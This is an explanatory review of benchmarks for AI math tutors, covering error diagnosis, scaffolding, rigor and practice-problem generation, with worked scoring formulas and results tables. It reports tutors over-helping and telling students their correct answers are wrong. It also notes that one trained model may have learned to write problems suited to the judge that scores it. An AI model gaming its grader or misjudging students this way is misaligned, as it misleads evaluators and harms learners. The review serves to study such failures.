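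The experts scored lower than five of the seven models on identifying mistakes, but highest on giving a clear next step. Their replies sometimes set a task without commenting on the error, such as "24 × 10 = ?", which contains no guidance but tells the student exactly what to do. A teacher who writes this has probably seen the mistake, but a grader who looks only at the words can't give credit for noticing it.

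Separate match rates also don't show how many replies meet every criterion. Given the five rates for Llama-3.1-405B, anywhere from 11% to 74% of its replies could have all five desired labels. The share is 11% if no reply failed on more than one criterion, and 74% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. An evaluator who has the labels can count the replies with all five desired labels, and should report the result.

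A more serious gap is that every MRBench conversation contains a mistake or confusion, so MRBench can't be used to detect a tutor that also objects to right answers. When Lee and colleagues gave five models more of the conversation, the share of cases in which the models called the student wrong rose from 56% to 80% on average. All five therefore seemed to improve on two datasets that contain only wrong answers, but they got worse on a dataset that also contains right answers, where the share of right answers they recognized fell from 44% to 20%. A test of how tutors handle mistakes therefore needs some students who haven't made one, including some with unusual but correct answers such as 10/12.

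### Newer scores

Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, published scores for four commercial models in July 2026. They used four of the MRBench criteria and conversations from the BEA 2025 competition:

| Tutor model | Identifies the mistake | Locates it | Gives guidance | Clear next step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 78 | 90 | 63.5 | 82.9 |
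| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98 | 75.5 | 90 | 59.5 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 77.5 | 90.5 | 54 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 46.5 | 74.0 |

An automatic grader produced these scores, so small differences between the models mean little. The drop from the first column to the fourth is much larger and appears in all four models. On these conversations, the models have nearly solved noticing that a student is wrong, but they are much worse at telling the student clearly what to do about it. The average doesn't show this gap. Claude averages 74%, but at most 46.5% of its replies can have passed all four criteria.

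In one conversation from the same competition, a student had to find the next smallest digit after 1 in 3591 and answered 9, with an explanation about place value. One tutor reply asked which of 3, 5 and 9 is smallest when viewed as single numbers, and human graders gave it the desired label on all four criteria. Another reply pointed out the confusion about place value and then gave the answer, 3. Graders marked it "yes" for identifying the mistake, locating it and giving guidance, but "no" for actionability, because it left the student nothing to do.

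In a third reply, the tutor said that the 9 is in the hundreds place, although the student had correctly said that it is in the tens place. The reply still got "yes" for identifying the mistake and partial credit for location and guidance. An evaluator who uses these criteria should add a separate check that the tutor's math is correct.

When a tutor withholds the answer, its hint about the underlying idea can be so general that the student doesn't know how to start. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) used match rates to compare two tutors that students had used in fall 2024 and fall 2025. The later tutor, which focused on misconceptions, avoided revealing the answer 99.65% of the time, compared with 89.15% for the earlier one, but its replies were less actionable on later assignments.

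### Whether the tutor should point out the error

MRBench always credits a tutor for showing where the mistake is, but finding the error is often part of what the student should learn. A student told "you can't add the bottom numbers" may fix this sum without considering whether 2/5 was a sensible answer. Reply C asks the student to consider that, but it misses the desired label on location because it leaves the student to find the error. A developer who trained a tutor to raise this match rate could end up with a tutor that over-scaffolds.

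Maurya and colleagues argue that a good reply points to the error and outlines what it is, so that the student can correct it in the next turn. Their argument is more convincing for long solutions. If a student has written ten lines of algebra, "look again at line 4" still leaves a lot to work out. The fraction sum has only one error to find, so naming it leaves the student little to do. The argument is also stronger once the student has looked for the error and failed to find it. Using one desired label for every conversation ignores both the length of the solution and whether the student has already searched.

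Dropping the criterion would create another problem, because an evaluator can't tell from a reply that omits the mistake's location whether the tutor withheld it or never found it. Both cases may have lowered the expert humans' score for locating mistakes, which was 63%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing what the tutor knows separately from what it tells the student. The reply then only has to fit the mistake, as Reply C does, and a separate test checks whether the tutor can name the wrong step.

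### KMP-Bench's error task

The error task in KMP-Bench is a test of this kind. The model gets a math problem and a solution in numbered steps. It has to judge whether the solution is right, identify the first wrong step, explain the error, and write a corrected solution. The model doesn't talk to a student, so being blunt doesn't lower its score.

Shi and colleagues score the correction separately and combine the other three parts into the MR-Score, which they took from an earlier benchmark by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*. The first part is a Matthews correlation, which measures how well the model's verdicts agree with the truth. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the model accepts, *b* the wrong ones it accepts, *c* the right ones it rejects and *d* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

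*M* = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

Suppose a model sees 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, accepts 30 of the right ones and rejects 45 of the wrong ones. Its verdict is correct 75% of the time, and

*M* = (30 × 45 − 5 × 20) / √(35 × 50 × 50 × 65) ≈ 0.52

A model that rejected everything would still be correct half the time, but its correlation would count as 0. In MR-GSM8K, Llama-3-8B rejected 98% of the wrong solutions, which would have looked almost perfect on a test with only wrong solutions. But it accepted only 3% of the right ones, and its correlation was 0.05.

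The second part is the share of wrong solutions for which the model names the first wrong step, and the third is the share for which it also gives a valid reason. With all three on a scale of 0 to 100, and a negative correlation counted as 0,

MR-Score = 0.2 × correctness + 0.3 × first wrong step + 0.5 × reason

The published results in MR-GSM8K confirm these weights. GPT-4-Turbo's parts are 63.3, 48.8 and 46.3, which gives 50.45, and its published score is 50.5. In KMP-Bench, GPT-4o has 64.0, 67.6 and 62.5:

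0.2 × 64.0 + 0.3 × 67.6 + 0.5 × 62.5 = 12.80 + 20.28 + 31.25 = 64.33

Shi and colleagues report 64.4, and rounding in the three parts can account for the difference.

Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to spread the models' scores apart, taking into account how hard each part is, and didn't base them on teaching. They check a model's reason only if it has named the right step, so a model that names the wrong step gets no credit for the step or the reason, which together make up 80% of the score. If KMP-Bench follows the same rule, GPT-4o gave a valid reason for 92% of the errors it located, and Llama-3.1-8B for 60%.

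Two models can also reach nearly the same overall score with different weaknesses. Shi and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different sets of tutoring conversations, which scored 24.0 and 23.5. The first got 47.8 for judging whether a solution was correct and 21.5 for finding the wrong step, while the second got 15.3 and 36.9. As a tutor, the second would more often tell students that their correct work was wrong.

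A good corrected solution is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. GPT-4o scored 90.9 for correction but only 62.5 for giving the reason. Models can simply solve the problem again, and sometimes they reach the right answer without doing even that. In one of Srivatsa and colleagues' examples, Matt will be twice James's age in five years, when James will be 35. The student made Matt half James's age instead. Qwen2.5-Math-72B was given the worked solution, with the answer 65, and had to correct the student's version. It kept the student's mistake and wrote several contradictory values for Matt's age, but it still ended on 65, so a program that checked only the final number would have passed it.

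Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and models that reason at length before answering do better. In the 2025 version of MR-GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models scored more than 20 points higher than the others.

### Whose mistakes are they?

The wrong solutions in KMP-Bench came from three small language models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Shi and colleagues chose weak models and raised the randomness of their output to get varied, plausible errors. Another model then rewrote the solutions as numbered steps, and the researchers threw out about 15% of cases because the rewriting had changed the reasoning. These checks make the errors consistent but don't show that children make them.

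Students' mistakes are likely to differ from a model's. A child who believes that you add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators will answer 2/5 here and 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5, and can explain the rule. A small model may add these fractions correctly and then lose track of a number two lines later, for no reason that a teacher could address. Zeng and colleagues, whose wrong solutions all came from one model, acknowledge that people may have different error patterns. Real students also often type only "2/5," so the tutor has to infer their steps.

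The error task is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can check written math, but a weaker test of whether it understands children. Evaluators can improve it on the second point by adding wrong answers from real classrooms, with a teacher's note on the likely cause. Lee and colleagues take a step toward this by using misconceptions that educators validated. Subjects such as essay writing may have no first wrong step to find, and Zeng and colleagues doubt that their own method suits the humanities.

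### From diagnosis to reply

A tutor model that can name the cause of an error may still not use that knowledge when it teaches. Lee and colleagues tested this by telling their tutors the simulated student's misconception in some sessions, a wrong one of the same broad type in others, and nothing about it in the rest. After tutoring, the students solved a new problem 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the right diagnosis, 80.8% when it had the wrong one, and 78.5% when it had none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

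Diagnosis may still be useful. The tutors may have ignored what was in the prompt, or the simulated students may have recovered after almost any tutoring, as simulated students often do. They solved only 6.6% of the problems without tutoring, so their confusion was real, but that doesn't show that they needed the right explanation. The judge may also have missed real differences.

A fixed conversation history lets an evaluator check more directly whether a tutor uses its diagnosis, without depending on how a simulated student learns. The evaluator writes two conversations that end with the same wrong answer to a fraction addition problem, 2/5. One student says, "I did it like multiplying," and the other says, "I got 2 pieces out of 5." The tutor should ask the first student why the multiplying rule would work for adding, and ask the second whether the five pieces are the same size. If both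 students get the same reply, the tutor has probably responded only to the wrong answer.

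## Grading how much help a tutor gives

Two students who give the same wrong answer may also need different amounts of help. Suppose both answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3. The first has drawn the fractions on bars, seen that the pieces don't match, and now written 2/5 for the third time with "i dont get it." The second has just solved 1/2 + 1/4 and 1/3 + 1/6 without help, changing the denominators correctly. The first probably lacks a method, while the second has one and forgot to use it.

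A grader might apply one of two simple rules to the tutor's reply:

| Reply | Under "never give away a key step" | Under "always scaffold" | For the stuck student | For the student who slipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut both bars into sixths. How many pieces is each one?" | Fail | Pass | Suitable | Too much help |
| "How could you check whether 2/5 makes sense?" | Pass | Fail | Too little help | Suitable |

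Each rule gives a reply the same grade in both conversations, so the grade has to be wrong for one of the students.

Zhang and colleagues object to existing benchmarks on these grounds. The grader in MathTutorBench is a model trained to score replies that scaffold above replies that give the answer away. MRBench always marks a tutor down for revealing the answer, and Scale Labs's TutorBench does the same when the tutor gives a hint.

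Such rules counter a real tendency. Kim (2026), in *Nobody Asked How I Got 5/7*, describes typing 2/3 + 3/4 = 5/7 a total of seven times into AI tools that students in Brooklyn use. Kim, who has taught for nine years, would have asked the student to show how they got the answer, but none of the tools did. However, *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) warns that withholding help can frustrate students and tempt them to bypass the tutor. Adak and colleagues add that even if a tutor keeps to a limit on help, that is not evidence that the student benefits.

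### Answer leakage and over-scaffolding

Answer leakage means giving away the answer, or a key step, that the student should work out. To grade it, the evaluator first lists what there is to work out. For 1/2 + 1/3, the list might be:

1. The pieces have to be the same size.
2. Sixths will work for both fractions.
3. The sum becomes 3/6 + 2/6.
4. The answer is 5/6.

The grader then marks each item the tutor stated before the student did and counts the marks across the whole session. Searching for "5/6" with a program is a quick first check, but it misses "five sixths," "10/12," and any steps the tutor gave away. In the four-turn session on this sum, the grader would mark the first three items, though the tutor never stated the answer.

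Whether a tutor over-scaffolds depends on the student as well as on what the tutor says. Telling the stuck student to use sixths leaks a key step, but it may be the right amount of help. A tutor can also over-scaffold without leaking anything, such as by asking five tiny questions of a student who could have done the sum alone. It makes sense to record leaks and over-scaffolding separately, and to treat a leak as a reason to check whether the student needed the help, unless the task forbids giving the answer.

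Some tasks have no answer for a tutor to leak. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) is about people writing their own math problems. A model can guide them as they revise a problem, or it can supply new wording that goes straight into the finished work. In the second case, the finished problem is weak evidence of what its writer can do. An essay tutor that offers a thesis sentence creates the same difficulty, so a leakage criterion for writing should cover any content the student could paste in.

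Ratings of single replies can't show whether a tutor follows Wood's rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success, as *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) points out. An evaluator could turn the rule into a score with his five levels of help:

contingency = (tutor turns where help moved in the right direction) / (tutor turns that follow a clear success or failure)

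Suppose a tutor starts with a Level 1 comment and the student fails. The tutor moves to Level 3, the student fails again, and the tutor demonstrates the step at Level 5. The student then succeeds, but the tutor demonstrates the next step too. The tutor adjusted its help in the right direction after two of the student's three attempts.

Small changes on such a scale are hard to grade automatically. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a study of one introductory AI course, the classifier made most of its errors at the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 of a similar scale. Replies that gave little help were also rare, so there were few examples for checking the classifier at the lower levels.

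### How TutorMoments works

TutorMoments, which Zhang and colleagues developed with the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), grades a tutor's help against what experienced teachers thought the situation called for:

1. A teacher reads the transcript of a real lesson and marks key moments where the tutor scaffolded or pushed for rigor, or should have done so. Several other teachers then assess the same moments. Each describes the situation, the tutor's action and the result.
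2. A language model extracts from each description whether the teacher thought the situation called for scaffolding or a push for rigor. The majority view becomes the label.
3. The teachers choose a cut point just after a student turn. The tutor model receives the whole transcript up to that point.
4. The tutor model writes three turns, with two turns by a simulated student between them.
5. A judge, which knows what the situation called for, describes what the tutor did. Further prompts break this description into separate actions and decide whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded.

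All 27 teachers had taught math for more than three years. They marked 1,536 moments in 122 transcripts, with an average of 3.5 teachers marking each moment.

In one of these moments, a student starts a new problem and says they don't need help. The human tutor asks guiding questions anyway, which would have earned full marks under an "always scaffold" rule. One teacher called the questions over-scaffolding, because they took away the student's chance to make sense of the problem alone and the tutor's chance to see what the student understood.

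Ai2's announcement of the *TutorMoments* benchmark (2026) gives an example of a replay in which the student is unsure what 4/4 means and just repeats "Four fourths." The real tutor stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1. The tutor model instead described a pizza cut into four pieces and asked what you have if you have all four. When the simulated student said "one whole," the tutor asked about 5/5, and then suggested working out 2/5 + 3/5 together. A test of one reply would have ended with the pizza question, before the tutor could respond to the student's answer.

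The simulated student gets a description of the real student and the full original transcript, including what the real student said after the cut, so that its mistakes will persist. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring tutors by the simulated student's progress, but dropped the idea because the student's behavior wasn't believable enough, so the scores cover only what the tutor does.

### When teachers disagree

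When several teachers judged whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed 68% of the time. When they judged whether it suited pushing for rigor, they all agreed 63% of the time. Three people answering yes or no at random would all agree 25% of the time, so the teachers share some standards, but they disagreed on about a third of the moments.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that some teachers were judging different points within the same moment. Others probably had different ideas about teaching. For the student who slipped, one teacher might want the tutor to ask the student to check their work, while another might think a quick reminder about denominators does no harm.

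Under a majority vote, a moment that split the teachers two to one counts as much as a unanimous one. Evaluators who have the individual votes should report scores for the unanimous moments separately. If a tutor scores much lower on the divided moments, that may be only because its choices match the minority vote.

After excluding tied votes, Zhang and colleagues had 738 scaffolding moments and 260 rigor moments. To balance the test, they used all the rigor moments and a random 260 of the scaffolding moments. The test therefore omits the moments that split teachers evenly, which may be where a tutor's judgment matters most. All the lessons also come from one US tutoring program, and teachers of subjects other than math may disagree in different ways.

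### Three measures over 520 moments

The scores are simple shares:

appropriate scaffolding = (scaffolding moments where the tutor scaffolds without over-scaffolding) / 260

appropriate rigor = (rigor moments where the tutor pushes for rigor without over-scaffolding) / 260

avoids over-scaffolding = (all moments where the tutor does not over-scaffold) / 520

With a short prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.615 on 160 scaffolding moments, 0.208 on 54 rigor moments and 0.462 overall on 240 moments.

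A tutor may both scaffold and push for rigor in the same replay. This is sensible, because a tutor that asks for an explanation and finds the student confused should be able to follow up with a hint. But over-scaffolding in any of the three turns cancels the credit.

The rigor score can therefore understate how often a tutor asks for harder thinking, because a tutor that over-scaffolds gets no credit for also asking for an explanation. Claude scored 0.208. It avoided over-scaffolding in 240 moments, of which 160 were successful scaffolding moments, so at most 80 were rigor moments. It must then have over-scaffolded in at least 180 of the 260 rigor moments, and it may have asked for an explanation in many of those. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 over-scaffolded in at least 240 of the 260.

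### What the tutor's prompt changes

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The "evaluation-aware" prompt explains the trade-off. It says the goal is deeper understanding rather than a correct answer, calls over-scaffolding the most common failure in tutoring, and warns against accepting a right answer without asking for more.

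| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding: plain | Aware | Appropriate rigor: plain | Aware | Avoids over-scaffolding: plain | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.831 | 0.462 | 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.792 | 0.437 | 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 | 0.896 | 0.223 | 0.712 | 0.546 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.646 | 0.598 | 0.817 |
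| GPT-5.5 | 0.269 | 0.773 | 0.046 | 0.531 | 0.173 | 0.665 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 | 0.712 | 0.088 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.181 | 0.738 | 0.023 | 0.404 | 0.188 | 0.598 |

Every score rises with the longer prompt, and the largest gains are in rigor. The ranking changes too. If you average the scaffolding and rigor scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.475 to 0.412 with the plain prompt, but Claude leads by 0.845 to 0.804 with the longer one. GPT-5.5 is well behind DeepSeek V4 Pro with the plain prompt but ahead with the longer one.

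A tutor score is therefore a score for a model and a prompt together. A company should test its tutor with the prompt students will get, and also run the same model with a short, plain prompt to see what the company's instructions add. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* recommends a similar comparison and treats whether students learn more as a separate question. The plain-prompt scores are the better guide for a student at home who types "act like a tutor" into a chatbot, although Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the popular apps add tutoring instructions.

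The seven models come from the original July 2026 paper, so the table is more useful for seeing the effect of a prompt than for choosing a model. Ai2 has since tested newer models, which can be compared on its *TutorMoments-Preview* leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks models by the average of appropriate scaffolding and appropriate rigor under the longer prompt, so it doesn't show which model is best for a student who gives no such instructions. It also reports speed. In the original test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took over 10 seconds per reply on average, but Ai2 notes that some newer models are fast and good.

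### Why the human scores are no ceiling

The human tutors in the transcripts were graded over the five turns after the same cut points. They scored 0.458 for appropriate scaffolding, 0.182 for appropriate rigor and 0.496 for avoiding over-scaffolding. Models with the plain prompt scored about the same, and most scores with the longer prompt were well above these.

The human tutors' scores are a poor estimate of what human tutors can do, because the teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better. A tutor who handled most of a lesson well would appear in the benchmark mainly through their mistakes. The tutors were trained volunteers or college students in a work-study program, and they did not receive the instructions in the longer prompt. Five spoken turns of fewer than ten words each may also leave a person little room to do anything the judge can credit.

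Human tutors also seem to fail differently. In about 18% of the moments, they neither over-scaffolded nor made the move the situation called for. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in 5% of its replays and GPT-5.5 in less than 2%. When those two models failed, they nearly always helped too much.

### Whether the tutor changes its moves

A replay can contain both kinds of move, so a tutor might do well on scaffolding and rigor by treating every student alike, for example by always giving a small hint and then asking for an explanation. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues compare the tutor's moves in the two situations.

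A model sorts the tutor's actions into 13 categories. Six are forms of scaffolding, such as hints, guiding questions and worked explanations. Four are forms of rigor: asking for reasoning, letting the student work alone, raising the difficulty, and asking the student to check their own work. The other three are neutral or off-task. Each tutor gets one set of action shares for scaffolding moments and another for rigor moments.

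Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are. If *pᵢ* is the share of move *i* in one situation and *qᵢ* its share in the other, then

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all moves of *pᵢ* × ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

It is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose a tutor has only two moves, hints and requests for an explanation. In rigor moments it uses each half the time, so *P* = (0.5, 0.5). In scaffolding moments 80% of its moves are hints, so *Q* = (0.8, 0.2). Then

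*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22

Swapping *P* and *Q* gives 0.19, so Zhang and colleagues report both directions. These are the results for the human tutors and three of the models, with scaffolding moments as *S* and rigor moments as *R*:

| Tutor | *D*(*S* ‖ *R*): plain | Aware | *D*(*R* ‖ *S*): plain | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.179 | – | 0.177 | – |
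| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.143 | 0.310 | 0.132 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.048 | 0.119 | 0.050 | 0.128 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 made almost the same moves whether the student was struggling or ready for more. The longer prompt more than doubled the divergence between its moves in these two situations, and did the same for Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus's rigor score quadrupled, but its divergence hardly changed. The longer prompt seems to have changed how Opus tutored both groups of students without making it distinguish more between them.

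A high divergence is not necessarily good, because a tutor would also have one if it gave hints to students who were ready for a challenge and challenges to students who were stuck. The measure only makes sense alongside the scores for appropriate scaffolding and rigor.

The paper's figures also can't be compared directly with newer ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated them from about 50 moments per situation and added one to the count of every move. This avoids dividing by zero but makes the two sets of shares look more alike. In the two-move example, with 10 actions in each situation, adding one changes (0.8, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.25) and lowers the divergence from 0.22 to 0.14. With 100 actions, the divergence falls only to 0.21. Ai2 later recalculated the divergences from about 260 moments per situation and warns against comparing the new values with those in the paper.

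### Judgment or instruction following

The longer prompt gives the tutor many of the judge's criteria. For example, both the prompt and the judge's instructions describe over-scaffolding as giving away answers or helping before the student shows a need for it. A high score could therefore mean that the tutor follows instructions well. The same applies to the SIT-Eval tutors that had all 12 rules in their prompt.

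The task is difficult because the prompt doesn't specify whether a particular student needs support or a challenge, so the tutor has to work that out from a transcript that may be hundreds of turns long. A tutor that simply refused to help would lose credit for scaffolding, but Claude Opus 4.8 improved on both measures.

But nearly all of the improvement coincided with a drop in over-scaffolding. With the longer prompt, Claude avoided over-scaffolding in 226 more moments and earned credit for appropriate scaffolding or rigor in 225 more. For GPT-5.5, the increases were 256 and 257. A tutor might make these gains by reading each student carefully, or by giving every student a little help and asking them all to explain.

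Two additions to the benchmark would help separate these possibilities. The evaluator could run a scripted tutor that asks "How did you get that?" in its first turn and gives a small hint in its second, whatever the student says. If the script scores nearly as well as Claude, Claude's score isn't much evidence of judgment. The evaluator could also pair moments that end in the same student turn, such as the two where the student wrote 2/5, and give credit only when the tutor responds suitably to both. A tutor that treats the two alike would then score zero on the pair, instead of getting one right by default.

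The AI tutors' moves also suggest that they may be following a formula. With the longer prompt, models asked students to justify their reasoning 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as human tutors did. When a moment called for rigor, they did almost nothing else more often. In scaffolding moments, they spread their changes over guiding questions, smaller steps and alternative representations. Ai2 found that human tutors used more varied moves and were much more likely to let students work alone.

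Asking students to explain their reasoning is good, but a student who has explained three sums in a row may learn more from trying 3/4 + 2/5 without interruption. TutorMoments gives every push for rigor the same credit, and its judge recognizes these pushes less reliably than scaffolding. An evaluator should therefore report how often a tutor uses each move, and read some of the replays to see whether the tutor asks for an explanation after every correct sum.

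## Grading the practice problems a tutor writes

A student who reaches 5/6 after several hints may only have followed the hints. The tutor can check by setting another problem, such as 1/4 + 1/5, and giving no hints. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) cites research that favors practice because students' errors reveal gaps in their understanding and show them where they were overconfident.

A tutor model often has to write its own practice problems instead of taking them from a textbook, because the best problem depends on what the student has just done. Benchmarks test two kinds: similar problems, which repeat the skill with new numbers or a new setting, and follow-up problems, which extend the first problem. An example of a follow-up is "You eat 1/2 of a cake and a friend eats 1/3. Two other people share the rest equally. How much does each of them get?" The student has to add the fractions,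 subtract the result from 1 and halve what is left, which gives 1/12.

### What a problem has to get right

In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) had teachers rate word problems that a language model wrote for grades 3 to 5. The first three failures below are examples from their paper, and the fourth is an illustration.

| Requirement | A problem that fails | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
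| It is solvable and unambiguous | Each batch of cookies takes 2 1/6 cups of flour. Maria has 3 1/6 cups. How much more does she need for all the batches? | It doesn't give the number of batches |
| Its solution is correct and readable | A teacher shares 378 pencils equally among 14 classrooms. How many are left? | The solution gets the right answer, 0, but keeps doubting and rechecking it |
| It targets the intended skill | A school has 24 boxes of 15 books and puts 8 books in each display. How many displays can it make? | It was meant for multiplication practice but also needs division |
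| Its difficulty suits this student now | 1/4 + 1/4, for a student who has just solved 1/4 + 1/5 alone | It leaves the student nothing new to work out |

Christ and colleagues grade the first three requirements, plus whether a teacher would be comfortable giving the problem to a student. One problem failed this last criterion because it required finding what fraction of a permission slip each of 13 students still had to return. They have no criterion for the fourth requirement because they match problems to a grade level's math standards, not to an individual student.

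### KMP-Bench's generation task

In KMP-Bench, Shi and colleagues test problem writing in a three-turn conversation. The model starts from a seed problem and its solution, then writes two new problems, one after the other, and solves each. If the task is to write similar problems, the first should be about as hard as the seed and the second should be harder.

A judge then marks each problem as pass or fail on several dimensions:

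- **Problem construction:** the problem is precise, complete and solvable.
- **Solution correctness:** the math in the solution is right.
- **Solution quality:** the solution is rigorous and clear.
- **Similarity:** the problem uses the same concepts as the seed, at the right difficulty. This applies only to similar problems.

The judge follows a very strict "fail-by-default" rule. It starts with a fail on each dimension and changes it to a pass only if none of the faults listed for that dimension apply. One fault listed for construction is allowing more than one approach, which many teachers would count in a problem's favor. Even 1/2 + 1/3 could fail, because a student can solve it with a drawing or with sixths.

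The score is the share of marks that are passes, and the published figures cover only the second of the two problems. Here they are beside the same models' scores for solving problems and for teaching in KMP-Dialogue:

| Model | Follow-up problems | Similar problems | Solving | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.3 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.3 | 78.1 | 82.2 | 58.3 |
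| KMP-LM-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 66.2 | 71.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 76.1 | 23.6 |

### Sound math or fit to a student

Shi and colleagues count problem writing among the tasks that need "deep pedagogical awareness," but their results cast doubt on this. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scores higher than GPT-4o on problem writing but much lower on teaching. Across the fourteen models with scores for all three skills, the average of the two problem-writing scores correlates at about 0.70 with solving and only 0.08 with teaching. Several of these models are closely related, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between them is large.

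The grading rules help explain this, since most of them concern whether the problem and its solution are sound, and none mentions a student. Even the similarity dimension measures difficulty against the seed problem. For follow-up problems, Shi and colleagues list only the first three dimensions, so it isn't clear that a follow-up has to extend the seed.

Math ability isn't enough to do well on the task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes worse problems than the general Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because it is bad at following instructions. Shi and colleagues trained the base version of the same math model on 150,000 tutoring conversations, and the resulting model, KMP-LM-7B, gains about 30 points on both kinds of problem. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated most of the material behind those conversations and is also the judge, so KMP-LM-7B may have learned to write problems that this judge scores highly.

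In *MATHWELL* (Christ, Kropko and Hartvigsen, 2024), teachers rated 250 word problems from each of several models on whether they were solvable, had accurate answers and were appropriate for students. MAmmoTH, a model specialized in math, scored higher on accuracy than the general Llama-2 (94.9% to 89.5%). But teachers found only 67.7% of its problems appropriate, compared with 81.0% of Llama-2's, and fewer of its problems met all three criteria (56.8% to 62.4%). Most of MAmmoTH's inappropriate problems were strange or unrealistic. Both models are long outdated, but the study shows that a math-tuned model can be more accurate and still write fewer problems that a teacher would use.

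### A right answer to an impossible problem

Suppose the seed problem is 1/2 + 1/3, and a tutor model writes this similar problem:

"Maya eats 1/2 of a pizza and Sam eats 2/3 of the same pizza. How much did they eat together?"

The model's solution rewrites the fractions as 3/6 and 4/6 and adds them to get 7/6. The sum is right, but Maya and Sam can't eat more than the whole pizza. Students who notice this may decide the answer must be wrong, and the rest have practiced ignoring what fractions mean.

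A careful judge would fail the problem on construction because it contradicts itself. It could still pass on the other three dimensions, so its score would be

(0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

No teacher could use this problem as written, yet it gets three quarters of the credit. It would get zero under a rule that required a problem to pass every check.

The choice of rule also affects how models compare. If one model makes one such mistake in each of 100 problems, and another writes 75 perfect problems and 25 that fail every check, both average 75%, but only the second has written any a teacher could use. As with MRBench's match rates, the average doesn't show how many problems passed every check. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B's similar problems, the share that did could be anywhere from 30% to 83%.

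In both *MATHWELL* and *EDUMATH*, Christ and colleagues used the every-pass rule, which requires a problem to meet every criterion. Under this rule, a single doubtful mark can fail a problem. In *EDUMATH*, two teachers rated each problem, and if they disagreed on any criterion, a third teacher rated it and the majority decided. The first two teachers agreed on each criterion 75% to 90% of the time, but they agreed on whether a problem met all four only 66% of the time. An evaluator should therefore also report the pass rate for each criterion.

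Neither rule helps if the judge misses the contradiction. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review, found that even the most advanced models of the time ignored the issues in 30% to 40% of nonsensical problems. Those models were answering problems rather than grading them, but a judge that works through the arithmetic may make the same mistake. In *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), an automatic grader was good at finding incomplete sentences and unsafe topics, but its marks did not correlate strongly with human marks on whether a problem was unsolvable or unsuitable for the grade. Shi and colleagues compared their judge with human graders only on KMP-Dialogue. One simple precaution is to have the judge restate the answer as part of the story before marking the problem, because the contradiction is easier to notice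 in "Together they ate 7/6 of one pizza" than in "7/6".

### What teachers and students thought of generated problems

*EDUMATH* had 1,372 people who identified as US teachers rate 3,012 problems written by Llama 3.3 70B. About half (1,552) met all four criteria, not counting some that the teachers accepted but a second model rejected. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 later reached 92.8%, but that score came from an automatic grader, which two human raters agreed with only about 75% of the time. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show how much better the newer models were.

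The automatic grader failed none of GPT-4o's problems for being inappropriate or unrealistic, but teachers who used GPT-4o to write problems for their own classes found several that were. In *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026), eight teachers created 212 problems for seventh graders on topics such as sports and video games, using a system that checked and revised each problem before the teacher saw it. The teachers accepted 166 without changes and made 179 requests about the other 46. One teacher objected to a problem about eating 7.5 boxes of macaroni and cheese, because people don't eat half a box. Another had to ask for circles to be put back in a problem, because the new version had become a general problem about proportions.

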